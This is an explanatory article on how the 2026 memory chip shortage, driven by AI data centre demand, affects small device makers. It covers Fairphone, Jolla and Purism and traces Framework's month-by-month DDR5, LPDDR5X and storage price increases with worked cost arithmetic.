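# How Fairphone and other small device makers are coping with the 2026 memory shortage

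## What memory chips are and how small device makers buy them

Memory chips for phones and computers have been scarce and expensive since late 2025, because AI data centre operators have bought a growing share of factory output. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, to cope, some small phone and laptop makers had redesigned their circuit boards, tested deliveries for used chips or placed orders without knowing the price. Executives at three of these companies said supply held them back more than price did, according to IT之家's *存储芯片短缺预计持续至2027年，低端数码设备市场承压* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story. One of them, Raymond van Eck of the Dutch company Fairphone, also said memory can make up almost 60% of the parts cost of a phone that sells for around $400.

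### Five small manufacturers

Fairphone has made modular phones, with parts that owners can replace, for more than a decade. In its impact report for 2025, it reported sales of 145,259 phones, up from 103,053 the year before, and revenue of €73.3 million. That was a company record. According to WinFuture's *Speicherkrise* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint expects phone shipments across the industry to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 1.08 billion. Those figures imply about 1.25 billion phones in 2025, of which Fairphone sold roughly one in 8,600.

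Jolla is smaller still. Former Nokia engineers founded the Finnish company, and its chief executive, Sami Pienimäki, spent ten years at Nokia, according to ITPro's *Meet the Jolla Phone, Europe’s community-developed smartphone aimed at business users*. Jolla's phone runs the company's own operating system, Sailfish OS, but can also run Android apps. By the end of February 2026, Jolla had 10,000 pre-orders worth just over €5 million (Jolla, 2026), and it then opened another batch of 1,000.

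Framework, an American company led by Nirav Patel, makes laptops that owners can open, repair and upgrade. Customers who buy its "DIY Edition" can bring their own memory, according to Framework's *Navigating the volatile silicon market*.

Pine64 and Purism serve people who want open-source hardware and software. In 2020, Pine64 released the PinePhone and Purism released the Librem 5, both of which run Linux. *Will Linux phones become a viable alternative to the Android/iOS duopoly?* (Batto, 2026) attributes the market's later stagnation partly to problems at the two companies. Pine64 also makes tablets and single-board computers, which are complete computers on one circuit board. It has stopped all manufacturing until at least mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux hardware manufacturing through at least mid-2027*. Purism's products, as Weaver listed them on the company's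 site in 2021, included a laptop, a mini PC, servers, a security key and two versions of its phone, one with American-made electronics.

### Working memory and storage

Every phone and computer needs two kinds of memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), usually called RAM, is the working memory that holds the programs and data in use. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. NAND flash is the storage. It traps charge in insulated cells, which hold it for years without power. Flash is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte. Phones use flash chips directly, and computers usually have them in a solid-state drive (SSD). When Jolla lists a phone with "12 GB" and "256 GB", the first number is DRAM and the second is flash.

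DRAM comes in several forms, and a device built for one can't use another. DDR5 is the current standard for desktops, many laptops and ordinary servers. Its chips sit on a removable card, called a DDR5 module, that plugs into a slot. The laptop-sized module is called a SO-DIMM. The repair company iFixit points out that people whose laptops have SO-DIMM slots may be able to add memory once supply recovers, which isn't possible if the memory is soldered.

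LPDDR is low-power DRAM for phones and thin laptops. It runs at a lower voltage to save battery power, and its fast, weak signals travel reliably only over very short distances, so manufacturers usually solder it next to the processor or on top of it. Buyers then can't change the amount of memory. A newer part, LPCAMM2, makes LPDDR replaceable. It is a flat, removable module that carries LPDDR chips and presses against contacts on the board, which keeps the signal path short. *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes*, an article from February 2026, mentions both Framework's removable SO-DIMMs and the soldered LPDDR5X (a faster version of LPDDR5) in its desktop computer. The company now sells LPCAMM2 as well.

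High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM for AI processors. Manufacturers stack thin DRAM chips, connect them vertically and place the stack beside the processor, where thousands of short connections can move data at once. In January 2026 SK Hynix showed a 16-layer, 48 GB stack that delivers more than 2 terabytes a second, according to Altium's *How AI Broke the Memory Market*. That stack holds as much DRAM as four of Jolla's 12 GB phones. However, HBM can't be repurposed for consumer electronics, according to Privacy Guides' *What can we do about the RAM and SSD shortage?* (2025).

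Phones and data centres first compete for wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes hundreds of chips at a time. Willison (2026) explains in *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* that manufacturers can process only so many wafers at once, and they divide them between DDR, LPDDR and HBM. A wafer used for HBM yields no phone memory. AI servers also compete for ordinary parts, because besides HBM they use DDR5 modules, flash drives and, more recently, LPDDR.

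Phone makers can also buy LPDDR and flash combined in a single package, sold under names such as uMCP and eMCP. This saves space on the board and means ordering one component instead of two. But the combined package has its own pattern of contacts, so a board designed for it has no place for separate DRAM and flash chips. If the package runs out, production stops even when separate chips are available. Jolla uses a combined package.

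### The bill of materials

The bill of materials, or BOM, is the total cost of the parts in one device, including the screen, battery, processor, memory, cameras and casing. It leaves out assembly, development, shipping, warranty repairs, tax, the retailer's cut and the manufacturer's margin, so it is always well below the retail price. Sixty per cent of the BOM of a $400 phone is therefore well under $240.

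Jolla gave early pre-order customers a fixed price, €499 in the first batch and €549 in the second. For the normal price after that, it could only estimate €599 to €699 including VAT. It would set the final price once it had settled the specification and the bill of materials, and it singled out memory as the volatile item. It later charged €649. In France, where VAT is 20%, that leaves about €541 before tax, which has to cover more than the parts.

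When memory prices rise, the total cost of a phone's parts rises, and so does memory's share of that total. In a hypothetical phone with €50 of memory and €150 of other parts, memory is 25% of the €200 total. If the price of memory triples and nothing else changes, the total rises to €300 and memory's share to 50%. The maker then has to deal with the extra €100 per phone by charging customers more, accepting a lower margin or fitting less memory.

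### How memory is sold

Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate DRAM production. They are also among the largest makers of flash. They can't respond quickly to a jump in demand because new capacity takes at least two years to build, as a memory executive told Reuters (2025).

Large customers buy directly from memory makers at a contract price, negotiated for about a quarter at a time. According to figures from the research firm TrendForce, quoted by WinFuture, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, a part that cost $20 at the end of 2025 would have cost about $39 one quarter later. TrendForce expected a slower rise of 13% to 18% in the third quarter, on top of the earlier increases.

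The spot price is what a buyer pays for chips available immediately on the open market. It changes daily and applies to a much smaller volume than contract sales. In a shortage it tends to rise well above the contract price, so companies without contracts pay the most, although they can pay less than contract buyers when there is a glut.

A contract price is of little use without an allocation, the quantity of chips that a supplier agrees to sell to a customer in a given period. Few people outside purchasing departments normally think about allocation, because suppliers have stock. DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of inventory at the end of 2024 but only two to four weeks by October 2025, according to the TrendForce figures in Reuters' report. A supplier with three months of inventory can fill an unplanned order, but when it has only three weeks' worth, nearly every chip already has a buyer.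 In Van Eck's view, as quoted by WinFuture, a company without an allocation cannot get chips, whatever it is willing to pay. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* similarly concludes that availability is overtaking price as the main worry across the market.

Companies too small to buy from the manufacturer can buy from distributors, module makers or brokers. Distributors buy in bulk and resell in smaller lots. Module makers buy chips, mount them on cards or build them into drives, and sell the finished product. Framework, for example, used to get its SSDs only from Sandisk, which makes flash itself, and has since added Adata and Phison. PC Gamer notes that Framework tests these drives extensively, but that performance may vary with the chips inside. Brokers trade surplus stock from anyone who has it and may know little about where it came from.

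Purism has gone further down this chain than most. In *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*, Pritchard (2026) reported in November that the company had turned to eBay for chips, and that a lot of five can be enough to keep its orders moving. A company that builds very few computers can work this way, at least for a while, but a large manufacturer could not run a production line like that.

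### Why small orders wait

If every phone used the same amount of memory, a company that sells 50 million phones a year would need about 340 times as much as Fairphone did in 2025, and 5,000 times as much as Jolla did for its first 10,000 phones. For the supplier, each customer means a negotiation, technical support and a delivery schedule, and these cost nearly as much for a small order as for a large one. Many suppliers of parts and materials therefore set a minimum order size. Fairphone wanted to use recycled polyester in its 2025 headphones but gave up because the minimum order was too large.

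A buyer's size may matter less in itself than the habits that go with it. Jim Handy, a memory analyst cited in Instrumental's *AI Demand Eats Memory Chip Supply*, says that memory makers do not formally rank customers by size and try to treat them fairly, but reward consistent orders, early forecasts and steady behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring for a small company with a good record, but steadiness is harder to offer at small volumes. Fairphone planned to sell 126,000 phones in 2025 and sold about 19,000 more, a surplus that would be negligible for Samsung but was 15% of Fairphone's plan. In a year of strict allocation, Fairphone might not have been able to get memory for those extra phones.

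Forecasts also now cover longer periods. In July, Han (2026) reported in *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* that device manufacturers were trying to lock in supply through such contracts. AI companies are well placed to do so. Samsung told investors that leading AI labs share their medium- and long-term forecasts with it directly, and the newsletter ZURB concludes that Samsung can now favour buyers who sign for several years. Jolla, which sells phones a thousand or so at a time, can't credibly promise how much memory it will need in 2029.

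A company with enough cash can also buy memory before it needs it. Apple doubled its inventory to $11.1 billion, according to ZURB. That is more than a hundred times Fairphone's revenue for 2025. Fairphone's operating profit that year, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, was €165,477, or a little over one euro per phone sold, which is too little to pay for a stockpile. Jolla has the same problem and tells customers that it sells in limited batches, and sets the memory for each batch, to manage its working capital.

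Framework can't afford to hoard either. IT之家 reports that it places early orders it cannot cancel, without knowing the final price, the delivery date or how many parts will arrive. Patel also told Reuters that the rush to secure and stockpile chips had made the shortage worse. Stockpiling was a sensible precaution for each buyer, but it left fewer chips for the others.

In December 2025, the research firm IDC (2025) expected high-volume computer makers to cope better and take market share from smaller and regional brands. But the shortage has affected large companies too. *Phone makers of all sizes are feeling the RAM crunch* (Johnson, 2026) reports that big and small phone makers at the 2026 Mobile World Congress trade fair almost all agreed that the shortage was hitting hard and that prices would rise.

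Van Eck thinks a small company can improve its access to scarce parts. In *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone*, a post on Fairphone's website, van Eck (2026) accepts that scale usually decides who gets parts, but credits years of fair dealing with suppliers for Fairphone's continued access to memory. He was promoting a new phone, so his claim should be treated with some caution, but it fits what Handy says about relationships. Fairphone also benefits from its sales to businesses and public bodies, which grew 47% in 2025 and give it predictable volumes to show suppliers.

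## 2023 to late 2025: AI data centres take a larger share of memory production

At the start of 2023, memory makers had far more chips than they could sell. Demand for PCs and phones had fallen after the pandemic, and stocks reached 31 weeks of supply in the first quarter, according to *The Chip Insider®*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights (Hutcheson, 2025).

The manufacturers had already begun to cut back. In October 2022 SK hynix (2022) reported that its operating profit had fallen 60.5% in a single quarter. It planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half and make fewer of its less profitable products. Micron lowered its capital spending from $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to between $7 billion and $7.5 billion in fiscal 2023, The Stack reported. Micron still expected to end fiscal 2024 with at least a tenth less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak, according to its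 *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024).

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies then rushed to build AI data centres, and memory makers gave more of their production to HBM as a result, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. For a time, leftover stock hid the effect on other customers. But TrendForce figures quoted by Reuters show that DRAM suppliers' inventories had fallen to between three and eight weeks of supply by July 2025, and to between two and four weeks by October. Most of the fall since late 2024 therefore came before the steepest price rises.

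Micron reported a little under 120 days of DRAM inventory, or about 17 weeks, in late 2025. That looks less alarming, but chipmakers' inventory figures include unfinished wafers, which spend months in the factory, so they don't show how many chips were ready to sell.

### How much ordinary memory HBM displaces

Micron told investors in June 2024 that HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same manufacturing process. The company repeated the ratio in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and said it would rise with each new generation of HBM. According to a summary by S&P Global (2026), a Micron executive put it at more than three to one. All these statements come from one manufacturer, but TrendForce's figures point in the same direction.

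The ratio has two main causes. An HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity, partly because the vertical connections take up room, and fewer HBM chips survive manufacturing and stacking. Wu's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024) put the extra area at 35% to 45% and the yield, the share of chips that work, at 20% to 30% below DDR5's, which implies a ratio of only about two. Two months later, TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) gave 60% extra area and a yield of 50% to 60%. If 90% of ordinary DRAM chips work, these figures give a ratio of 1.6 × 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 2.6.

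TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of both wafers and bits at the three big manufacturers, so the ratio can be calculated directly.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied wafer use per bit, compared with other DRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
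| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

These estimates suggest that HBM's share of wafers will grow about fourfold between 2023 and the end of 2026. Willison, summarising an essay by David Oks, describes a tenfold rise, from 2% until recently to 20% by the end of 2026. The 20% is close to TrendForce's 22%, but the 2% is probably a share of bits, because TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) estimated that HBM made up 2% of DRAM bits in 2023. At three to one, those bits would have taken nearly 6% of the wafers. Much of the growth happened early, since Wu expected HBM to take 14% of capacity by the end of 2024.

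Suppose the world's DRAM wafers would yield 40 billion gigabytes a year if manufacturers used them only for ordinary memory, which is roughly the right scale for the industry. Moving 1% of the wafers to HBM would remove 400 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 33 million phones with 12 GB each, and produce about 133 million gigabytes of HBM. Raising HBM's share of wafers from 6% to 22% would remove 6.4 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If phones normally took a quarter of ordinary DRAM and every product lost the same proportion, phone makers would be short of 1.6 billion gigabytes, enough for 133 million phones.

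But the example leaves out growth. Manufacturers get more bits from each wafer as they improve their processes, and Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to rise by about 20% in 2026. If HBM goes from 8% to 9% of those bits, the supply of all other DRAM still grows by almost 19%. HBM has slowed that growth, but it can't explain the shortage by itself. Data centres were also buying much more ordinary DRAM.

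### AI servers use phone memory too

One rack of NVIDIA's GB300 system, a cabinet full of AI processors, contains 20 TB of HBM3E and 17 TB of LPDDR5X, according to Framework. The LPDDR5X alone would be enough for a thousand laptops, or about 1,400 phones with 12 GB each. Because HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the rack's HBM displaces another 60 TB of DRAM, enough for 5,000 more phones. Two racks take more wafer capacity than the memory in Jolla's first 10,000 phones. If every phone Fairphone sold in 2025 had 12 GB, their memory would take about as much wafer capacity as 23 racks. Framework notes that a single AI data centre can hold thousands of these racks.

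Server makers have adopted LPDDR because it saves electricity. Micron says its LPDDR server modules use a third of the power of DDR modules. As a result, according to Fortune (2026), Nvidia now competes with Apple, Samsung and every Android phone maker for the same memory. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that data centres will consume about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, leaving about 30% for phones, PCs, cars and everything else.

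TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) found that by September the three big manufacturers were giving their most advanced capacity mainly to server DRAM and HBM, at the expense of PCs and phones. In October, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for open-ended orders for whatever it could deliver, at any price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reports that cloud companies' willingness to pay led manufacturers of other products to raise their own offers to secure supply.

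In the quarter that ended in late November 2025, Micron's phone and PC memory unit shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, but its revenue rose 13% and its gross margin rose 17 percentage points to 54%. The unit that serves large cloud customers had a margin of 66%, so Micron still had a strong reason to favour those customers.

HBM had been the most lucrative use of a wafer, but TrendForce estimates that from the first quarter of 2026 a wafer used for 64 GB DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue. HBM prices are set once a year, so they lagged behind the rapid increases in other memory prices. The change did not help phone makers, because standard server memory had become another profitable alternative to LPDDR.

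Older types of memory ran short because manufacturers planned to stop making them. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would stop making one kind of DDR4 in 2025, and Micron announced in June 2025 that it would stop shipping DDR4 and LPDDR4, the older phone memory, within six to nine months. Competition from the Chinese manufacturer ChangXin had made these products less attractive to produce. Hutcheson adds that the threat of American tariffs in April 2025 made a slowdown later that year seem likely. Instead, sales held up, and DDR4 became more expensive than the newer DDR5. Samsung then extended production, according to Reuters' sources. These changes mattered to makers of cheap phones and small computers because many of their designs still depend on the older chips.

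Flash storage came under similar pressure. Hard disks were scarce and AI systems needed more storage, so cloud companies ordered more SSDs. Yet TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that Samsung and SK Hynix would reduce or limit their investment in flash and concentrate on HBM and other DRAM, and that flash supply would remain tight throughout 2026.

### Why new factories take years

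A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS. The company first has to build a cleanroom, a very large hall with filtered air, and then order, install and adjust the machines. Engineers must then gradually raise the share of working chips before the factory can produce in volume, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

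Micron was already building its first new Idaho factory in June 2024, but in December 2025 it expected the first wafers only in mid-2027. It planned to start building a second Idaho factory in 2026 and to have it running by the end of 2028. A New York factory would add supply only from 2030. Production adds a further delay, as HBM takes more than two quarters from the start of a wafer to final packaging.

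Memory makers had little spare factory space in the meantime. TrendForce reported in November 2025 that only Samsung and SK Hynix could expand their DRAM lines, and only slightly. It expected the industry's capital spending on DRAM to grow from $53.7 billion in 2025 to $61.3 billion in 2026, but to have minimal effect on output in 2026. Some of the money would go towards HBM and better processes in existing buildings.

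Better manufacturing processes are the quickest way to get more memory. A wafer made with Samsung's newest process, called 1c, holds about 70% more bits than one made with its older 1a process, according to Patel and colleagues. But a new process produces many faulty chips at first, and a factory may lose output while it changes equipment. Progress has also slowed. DRAM density once grew roughly a hundredfold in ten years, but it has only about doubled over the past decade. Memory cells now hold so little charge that shrinking them further makes them harder to read reliably.

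### AI demand and the earlier investment cuts

William Keating, who heads the consulting firm Ingenuity, gives memory makers a large share of the responsibility for the shortage, which most accounts blame on AI. In *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices* (Forster, 2025), he accepts that AI demand exceeded expectations, but says manufacturers had also been "drastically cutting" their spending on new capacity. In his view, they did this deliberately to prevent another price collapse like the one that had cost them tens of billions of dollars.

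Memory makers had good reason to fear a glut. In the mid-1990s, when Windows PCs needed much more memory than earlier machines, high prices encouraged manufacturers to announce about 50 new factories in two years. By 1996 there was too much memory, and prices fell by more than 60%. Patel and colleagues count about 20 significant DRAM makers at that time and only three or four today. Similar gluts followed the booms of 2010 and 2017–2018. The danger remained in late 2024, when TrendForce's *DRAM Suppliers Must Carefully Plan Capacity to Maintain Profitability* (2024) warned that new expansion plans could raise DRAM output by 25% in 2025.

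Reversing the capacity cuts could have added substantially to supply. Micron had 25.7% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If its share of wafers was similar, returning to its 2022 capacity would have added perhaps 3% to the world's total. If Samsung and SK Hynix had cut their capacity by the same proportion, which is uncertain, reversing all the cuts would have added more than a tenth. By comparison, HBM took 18% of wafers at the end of 2025. Factories begun in 2022 or 2023 would also have started production at about the time the extra supply was needed.

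The cuts probably mattered less than AI. Without the data centres, even the reduced capacity would probably have been enough, since phone sales grew by only a low single-digit percentage in 2025 and PC sales by a high single-digit one, according to Micron's estimates. Server sales grew in the high teens, well above the 10% that Micron had forecast a quarter earlier. More factories would probably have made the shortage milder but not prevented it, because some of the richest companies in the world were willing to buy all the memory they could get.

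The manufacturers' caution is easier to defend in 2022, when they had falling profits and unsold chips, than in 2024. By June 2024, Micron was predicting that HBM would make all DRAM scarce. It told investors that the tight supply would help restore the profits needed for future investment, and that it would keep its spending disciplined. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) calls AI the primary driver of the shortage and deliberate restraint a compounding factor. AI demand seems to have caused the shortage, and the earlier cuts seem to have made it deeper and slower to resolve.

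### Prices and forecasts at the end of 2025

Contract prices rose faster than even specialists expected. On 24 September, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM would cost 8% to 13% more in the fourth quarter than in the third. On 29 October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to between 18% and 23%, and by 26 November it was 45% to 50%. At that rate, a company that had planned in September to pay about $22 for a part that cost $20 in the third quarter would have to pay almost $30. For the number of phones Fairphone sold in 2025, the difference would exceed $1 million, several times the company's operating profit.

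Small buyers faced even less predictable prices. A component trader in Shenzhen told Reuters that distributors' quotes, which used to last a month, now expired after a day and sometimes after an hour. In Tokyo's Akihabara district, the price of 32 GB of DDR5 rose from around 17,000 yen in mid-October to more than 47,000 yen within weeks. By mid-December Framework had raised its DDR5 prices by 50%, the first of many increases.

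On 3 December, Micron (2025) announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and SSDs to consumers for 29 years. It would continue shipments until February 2026 and still honour warranties. Micron was unusually open about which customers came first, saying it wanted to "improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". People who buy their own memory for a laptop or desktop lost a familiar option, but Micron continued to sell to device makers, including Framework. Two weeks later, Micron said that it could not meet demand in any part of the market.

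IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), published on 18 December, predicted that DRAM supply would grow by 16% in 2026 and flash supply by 17%, and described both rates as low by historical standards. Micron estimated growth of around 20% for each. SK Hynix had told analysts that the shortage would last until late 2027. A marketing executive at the Chinese phone maker Realme said that memory costs could force the company to raise its prices by 20% to 30% by June 2026.

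IDC set out two unfavourable scenarios in addition to its official forecasts. In the milder one, phone sales would fall by 2.9% in 2026, average phone prices would rise by 3% to 5%, and PC sales would fall by 4.9%. In the worse one, phone sales would fall by 5.2%, average phone prices would rise by 6% to 8%, and PC sales would fall by 8.9%. IDC assumed at the time that memory made up 15% to 20% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone and 10% to 15% of that of an expensive one.

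Counterpoint now expects phone shipments to fall more than twice as far as in the pessimistic scenario. Its own forecast in late 2025 was for memory prices to rise by perhaps another 20% in early 2026, but contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter alone.

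## November 2025 to June 2026: Framework passes on rising memory costs month by month

Few device makers disclose what they pay for memory, but Framework comes closer than most. Its chief executive, Nirav Patel, has logged and explained price changes on the company's blog, with dates, since December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *DIY PC maker Framework's desktops finally succumb to RAM apocalypse* describes the company as more open about its price increases than the big PC makers.

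Framework first responded by removing standalone memory modules from its online shop on 25 November 2025, to stop scalpers from buying up the stock, PC Gamer (2025) reported. It had not yet raised any prices, and it wanted to keep the memory for people buying a DIY Edition laptop. Tom's Hardware (2025) found that almost every kit had gone. Owners who wanted to upgrade their laptops now had to buy memory elsewhere.

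### DDR5 from $5 to as much as $18 per gigabyte

The first price rise came about two weeks later. *Framework hikes DDR5 memory prices for DIY products* (Saha, 2025) reported on 12 December that Framework had raised the price of the DDR5 modules in its DIY laptops by 50%, but had left the prices of ready-built laptops and its desktop computer alone. A price list reproduced by 3DTested runs from $60 for 8 GB to $720 for 96 GB. Every size works out at $7.50 per gigabyte, which implies a price of $5 before the rise.

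On 24 December Framework raised the price again, to $10 per gigabyte for 8 GB, 16 GB and 32 GB modules. Itdaily's *Framework is increasing DDR5 memory prices again due to RAM shortages* reports that the 48 GB module went from $240 to $620, or almost $13 per gigabyte. The $240 price dates from before the first increase. The module already cost $360 by mid-December, so it rose by 72% in under two weeks.

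Framework charged $12 to $16 per gigabyte in February, depending on module size, and $13 to $18 in March. At those March prices, 32 GB cost between $416 and $576, up from $160 in November. Most DDR5 prices then stayed the same until the end of June.

| Date of update | DDR5 modules, per GB | Framework Desktop (soldered LPDDR5X) | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 12 December 2025 | $7.50 | No change | No change |
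| 17 and 24 December | $10, more for 48 GB | No change | Raised |
| 12 January 2026 | No change announced | Up $40 to $460 | No change announced |
| 11 February | $12–16 | Up 6–16% | No change |
| 9 March | $13–18 | Raised | Some drives raised |
| 6 April | No change | 128 GB version raised | One 4 TB drive raised |
| 12 and 27 May | 8 GB modules raised | 128 GB version raised | Several sizes raised |
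| 15 June | No change | 128 GB version raised | Most sizes raised |

Between late December and March, Framework raised its prices for most memory modules by 30% to 80%, less than the near doubling of DRAM contract prices in the first quarter. Framework buys finished modules, partly through distributors, and some of the distributors' price increases may have come before January. It was also still selling memory it had bought at lower prices.

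### Why the price lags behind the market

Framework sets its memory prices as close as it can to the weighted average cost of its stock. This is the average price it paid for the memory it holds, with larger purchases counting for more.

Suppose a company has 1,000 GB of memory that cost $5 per gigabyte and buys another 1,000 GB at $15. Its average cost is then $10 per gigabyte, and it charges that price even though new memory costs $15.

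The company then sells half its stock, leaving 1,000 GB at an average cost of $10. It buys another 1,000 GB, again at $15, and the average becomes ($10,000 + $15,000) ÷ 2,000, or $12.50. The market price hasn't changed, but the customer now pays 25% more. If the company repeats this, the average rises to $13.75 and then to about $14.38. The gap between its price and the market price halves each time because the company replaces half its stock.

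The general rule is:

new average = *k* × old average + (1 − *k*) × market price

where *k* is the share of the stock left over from before. A company that sells nearly everything before it reorders has a *k* close to zero, and its price follows the market almost immediately. A company with a very large stock has a *k* close to one, and its price hardly moves. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of single-board computers, is in that position with some of its older boards. It holds several years' worth of the LPDDR2 memory they use and doesn't expect to change their prices, although it has raised those of newer boards.

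Patel's explanations fit this arithmetic. In March he said DDR5 had gone up because suppliers were charging more and Framework had sold the cheaper modules that had been holding the average down. In May he reported that DDR5 costs had been fairly stable for a few months, but Framework still raised the price of 8 GB modules because its cheap ones had run out. Prices for the other sizes stayed the same, though some of them went up in November for the same reason.

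In late May Framework raised the price of its 128 GB desktop ahead of its usual monthly schedule, because large orders from businesses had used up the machines built with cheaper memory. Later customers had to pay the current market price for memory.

This way of setting prices is good for customers while costs are rising, but it leaves the company short of cash to restock. In the example, the company sells 1,000 GB at $10 per GB and receives $10,000, which buys only 667 GB at $15. It needs another $5,000 to replace everything it sold. Wccftech's *Framework Announces Another Memory Price Hike* quotes Framework as saying it was "absorbing a lot of the cost increase". That is plausible if Framework was comparing its prices with the cost of replacing the memory, but it hasn't published the amount.

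The company's average cost also lags when prices fall. If the market price fell back to $5 when the company's average was $14.38, the next round of buying would bring the average down only to $9.69, nearly twice the market price. Customers who could buy memory elsewhere would do so, and the company would have to sell its expensive stock at a loss or wait.

### Soldered memory and storage kept getting more expensive

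The Framework Desktop is a small computer with 32, 64 or 128 GB of LPDDR5X memory. At launch it cost $1,099 with 32 GB and $1,999 with 128 GB. Its AMD processor needs soldered memory, as Tom's Hardware explains, so customers can't buy the machine without memory and add their own.

Framework kept those prices through December, and Patel called the 128 GB version a bargain. On 12 January, Framework raised the prices of the 32 GB and 64 GB versions by $40 each, to $1,139 and $1,639, and the 128 GB version by $460, to $2,459, according to Engadget's *Framework increases Desktop prices by up to $460 due to RAM crisis*. The 128 GB version has eight 16 GB chips, the capacity that had risen most in price, and its increase works out at $57.50 per chip.

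Desktop prices then rose every month through June. By March the cheapest version cost $1,269, according to the news site Briefly's summary of The Verge's reporting. That was 15% more than at launch. From April the increases applied to the 128 GB version. DDR5 prices had levelled off by then. Tom's Hardware's *Framework warns of even more rising RAM and SSD prices through 2026* (2026) reported both developments in the same monthly update.

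Framework has not explained why the costs of the two kinds of memory diverged. Competition from AI servers for LPDDR is one likely cause. Some of the demand for the Desktop also comes from AI, since Framework advertises the 128 GB version as a cheap way to run large AI models at home or in an office.

Storage prices followed a different course. Patel reported rapid cost increases in mid-December, and Framework raised prices on 17 December. But it had bought enough drives in 2025 to hold prices steady in January and February, and still sold some 8 TB drives for much less than other shops. The cheaper stock began to run out in March. By May Framework had used up much of it, and new drives cost several times as much. In June it raised prices for most capacities.

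SSD prices in shops had risen too, though by how much is less clear. Notebookcheck's *Framework says DDR5 memory costs 'remain fairly stable' as it raises prices* puts the increase at three to four times, but its examples show much smaller rises. A 1 TB WD Black SN850X, a fast drive that Framework also sells, had gone from $160 to about $250. A used 1 TB SN770, a simpler model, cost $200, while a new one had once cost $100 to $129.

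Framework also makes Storage Expansion Cards, small flash drives that slide into a bay in the side of its computers. It raised the price of the 250 GB card in April and paused production of it in June, because new ones would have cost many times the original price.

### What Framework promised its customers

When Patel announced the first increase, he made three commitments modelled on how Framework had handled American tariffs earlier in 2025. The company would explain every price change, raise prices only to cover higher costs while absorbing some of those costs where it could, and lower prices again when its costs fell.

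Framework has kept the first promise, publishing at least one update every month from December to June. There is also some evidence that it has kept the third. In April it secured cheaper processors and returned some versions of its Laptop 16 to their original prices. In June it found a less expensive SSD for the new Laptop 13 Pro and passed the saving on, even to people who had already ordered. These reductions were small, and neither involved DRAM, while nearly everything else went up in price.

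Framework also honours the price at which a customer placed a pre-order, even if the machine ships months later. If someone ordered 32 GB at $10 per gigabyte and the memory cost Framework $15 per gigabyte when it built the laptop, the company would lose $160 on that order. The customer takes almost no risk, because pre-orders are fully refundable until the machine is ready to ship. But anyone who changes the memory or storage in an existing order pays the new price for that item. In July the cost of LPCAMM2 modules rose so steeply that Framework gave some customers less memory than they had ordered.

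People who buy a DIY Edition laptop can avoid Framework's memory prices by reusing old modules or buying memory elsewhere. In December Patel said that the company would add a link to PCPartPicker, a price comparison site, to its memory selection page. Framework also suggested in a post that month that customers could add more memory once prices had come down. Tom's Hardware's *Framework's latest update brings more bad news about memory and storage pricing* reported that by February some modules were cheaper in other shops, and that Framework recommended buying those there.

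In an interview for Lon.TV's *The RAM Crisis Explained* (2026), Patel said the option to buy a laptop without memory had helped Framework through the shortage, since customers who find their own memory take on part of the burden. Framework can sell a laptop even when it has no memory for it. The option also limits what the company can charge for memory, because customers would buy it elsewhere if the price were inflated. But the total cost of the computer still rises, and buyers without spare modules pay the market price either way.

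When Framework's memory is cheaper than everyone else's, people have a reason to buy it for resale. Removing standalone modules from the shop blocked the simplest way to do this, but a scalper could still order a laptop with a lot of memory, keep the modules and return the laptop. So in December Framework began requiring customers who return a laptop to return its memory too. By 9 February Framework (2026) had extended the rule to desktops and storage. Customers still have 30 days from shipping to return a product.

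Geerling (2025), in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All*, wrote on 4 December that a 64 GB DDR5 kit he had bought for $209 earlier in the year now cost $650. Framework charged $480 for 64 GB after its first increase. If laptop modules also sold for about $650, a scalper could have made about $170 on each order, less any return costs that Framework deducted. Framework's second increase, to $640, removed most of that profit.

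### How far the record applies to other companies

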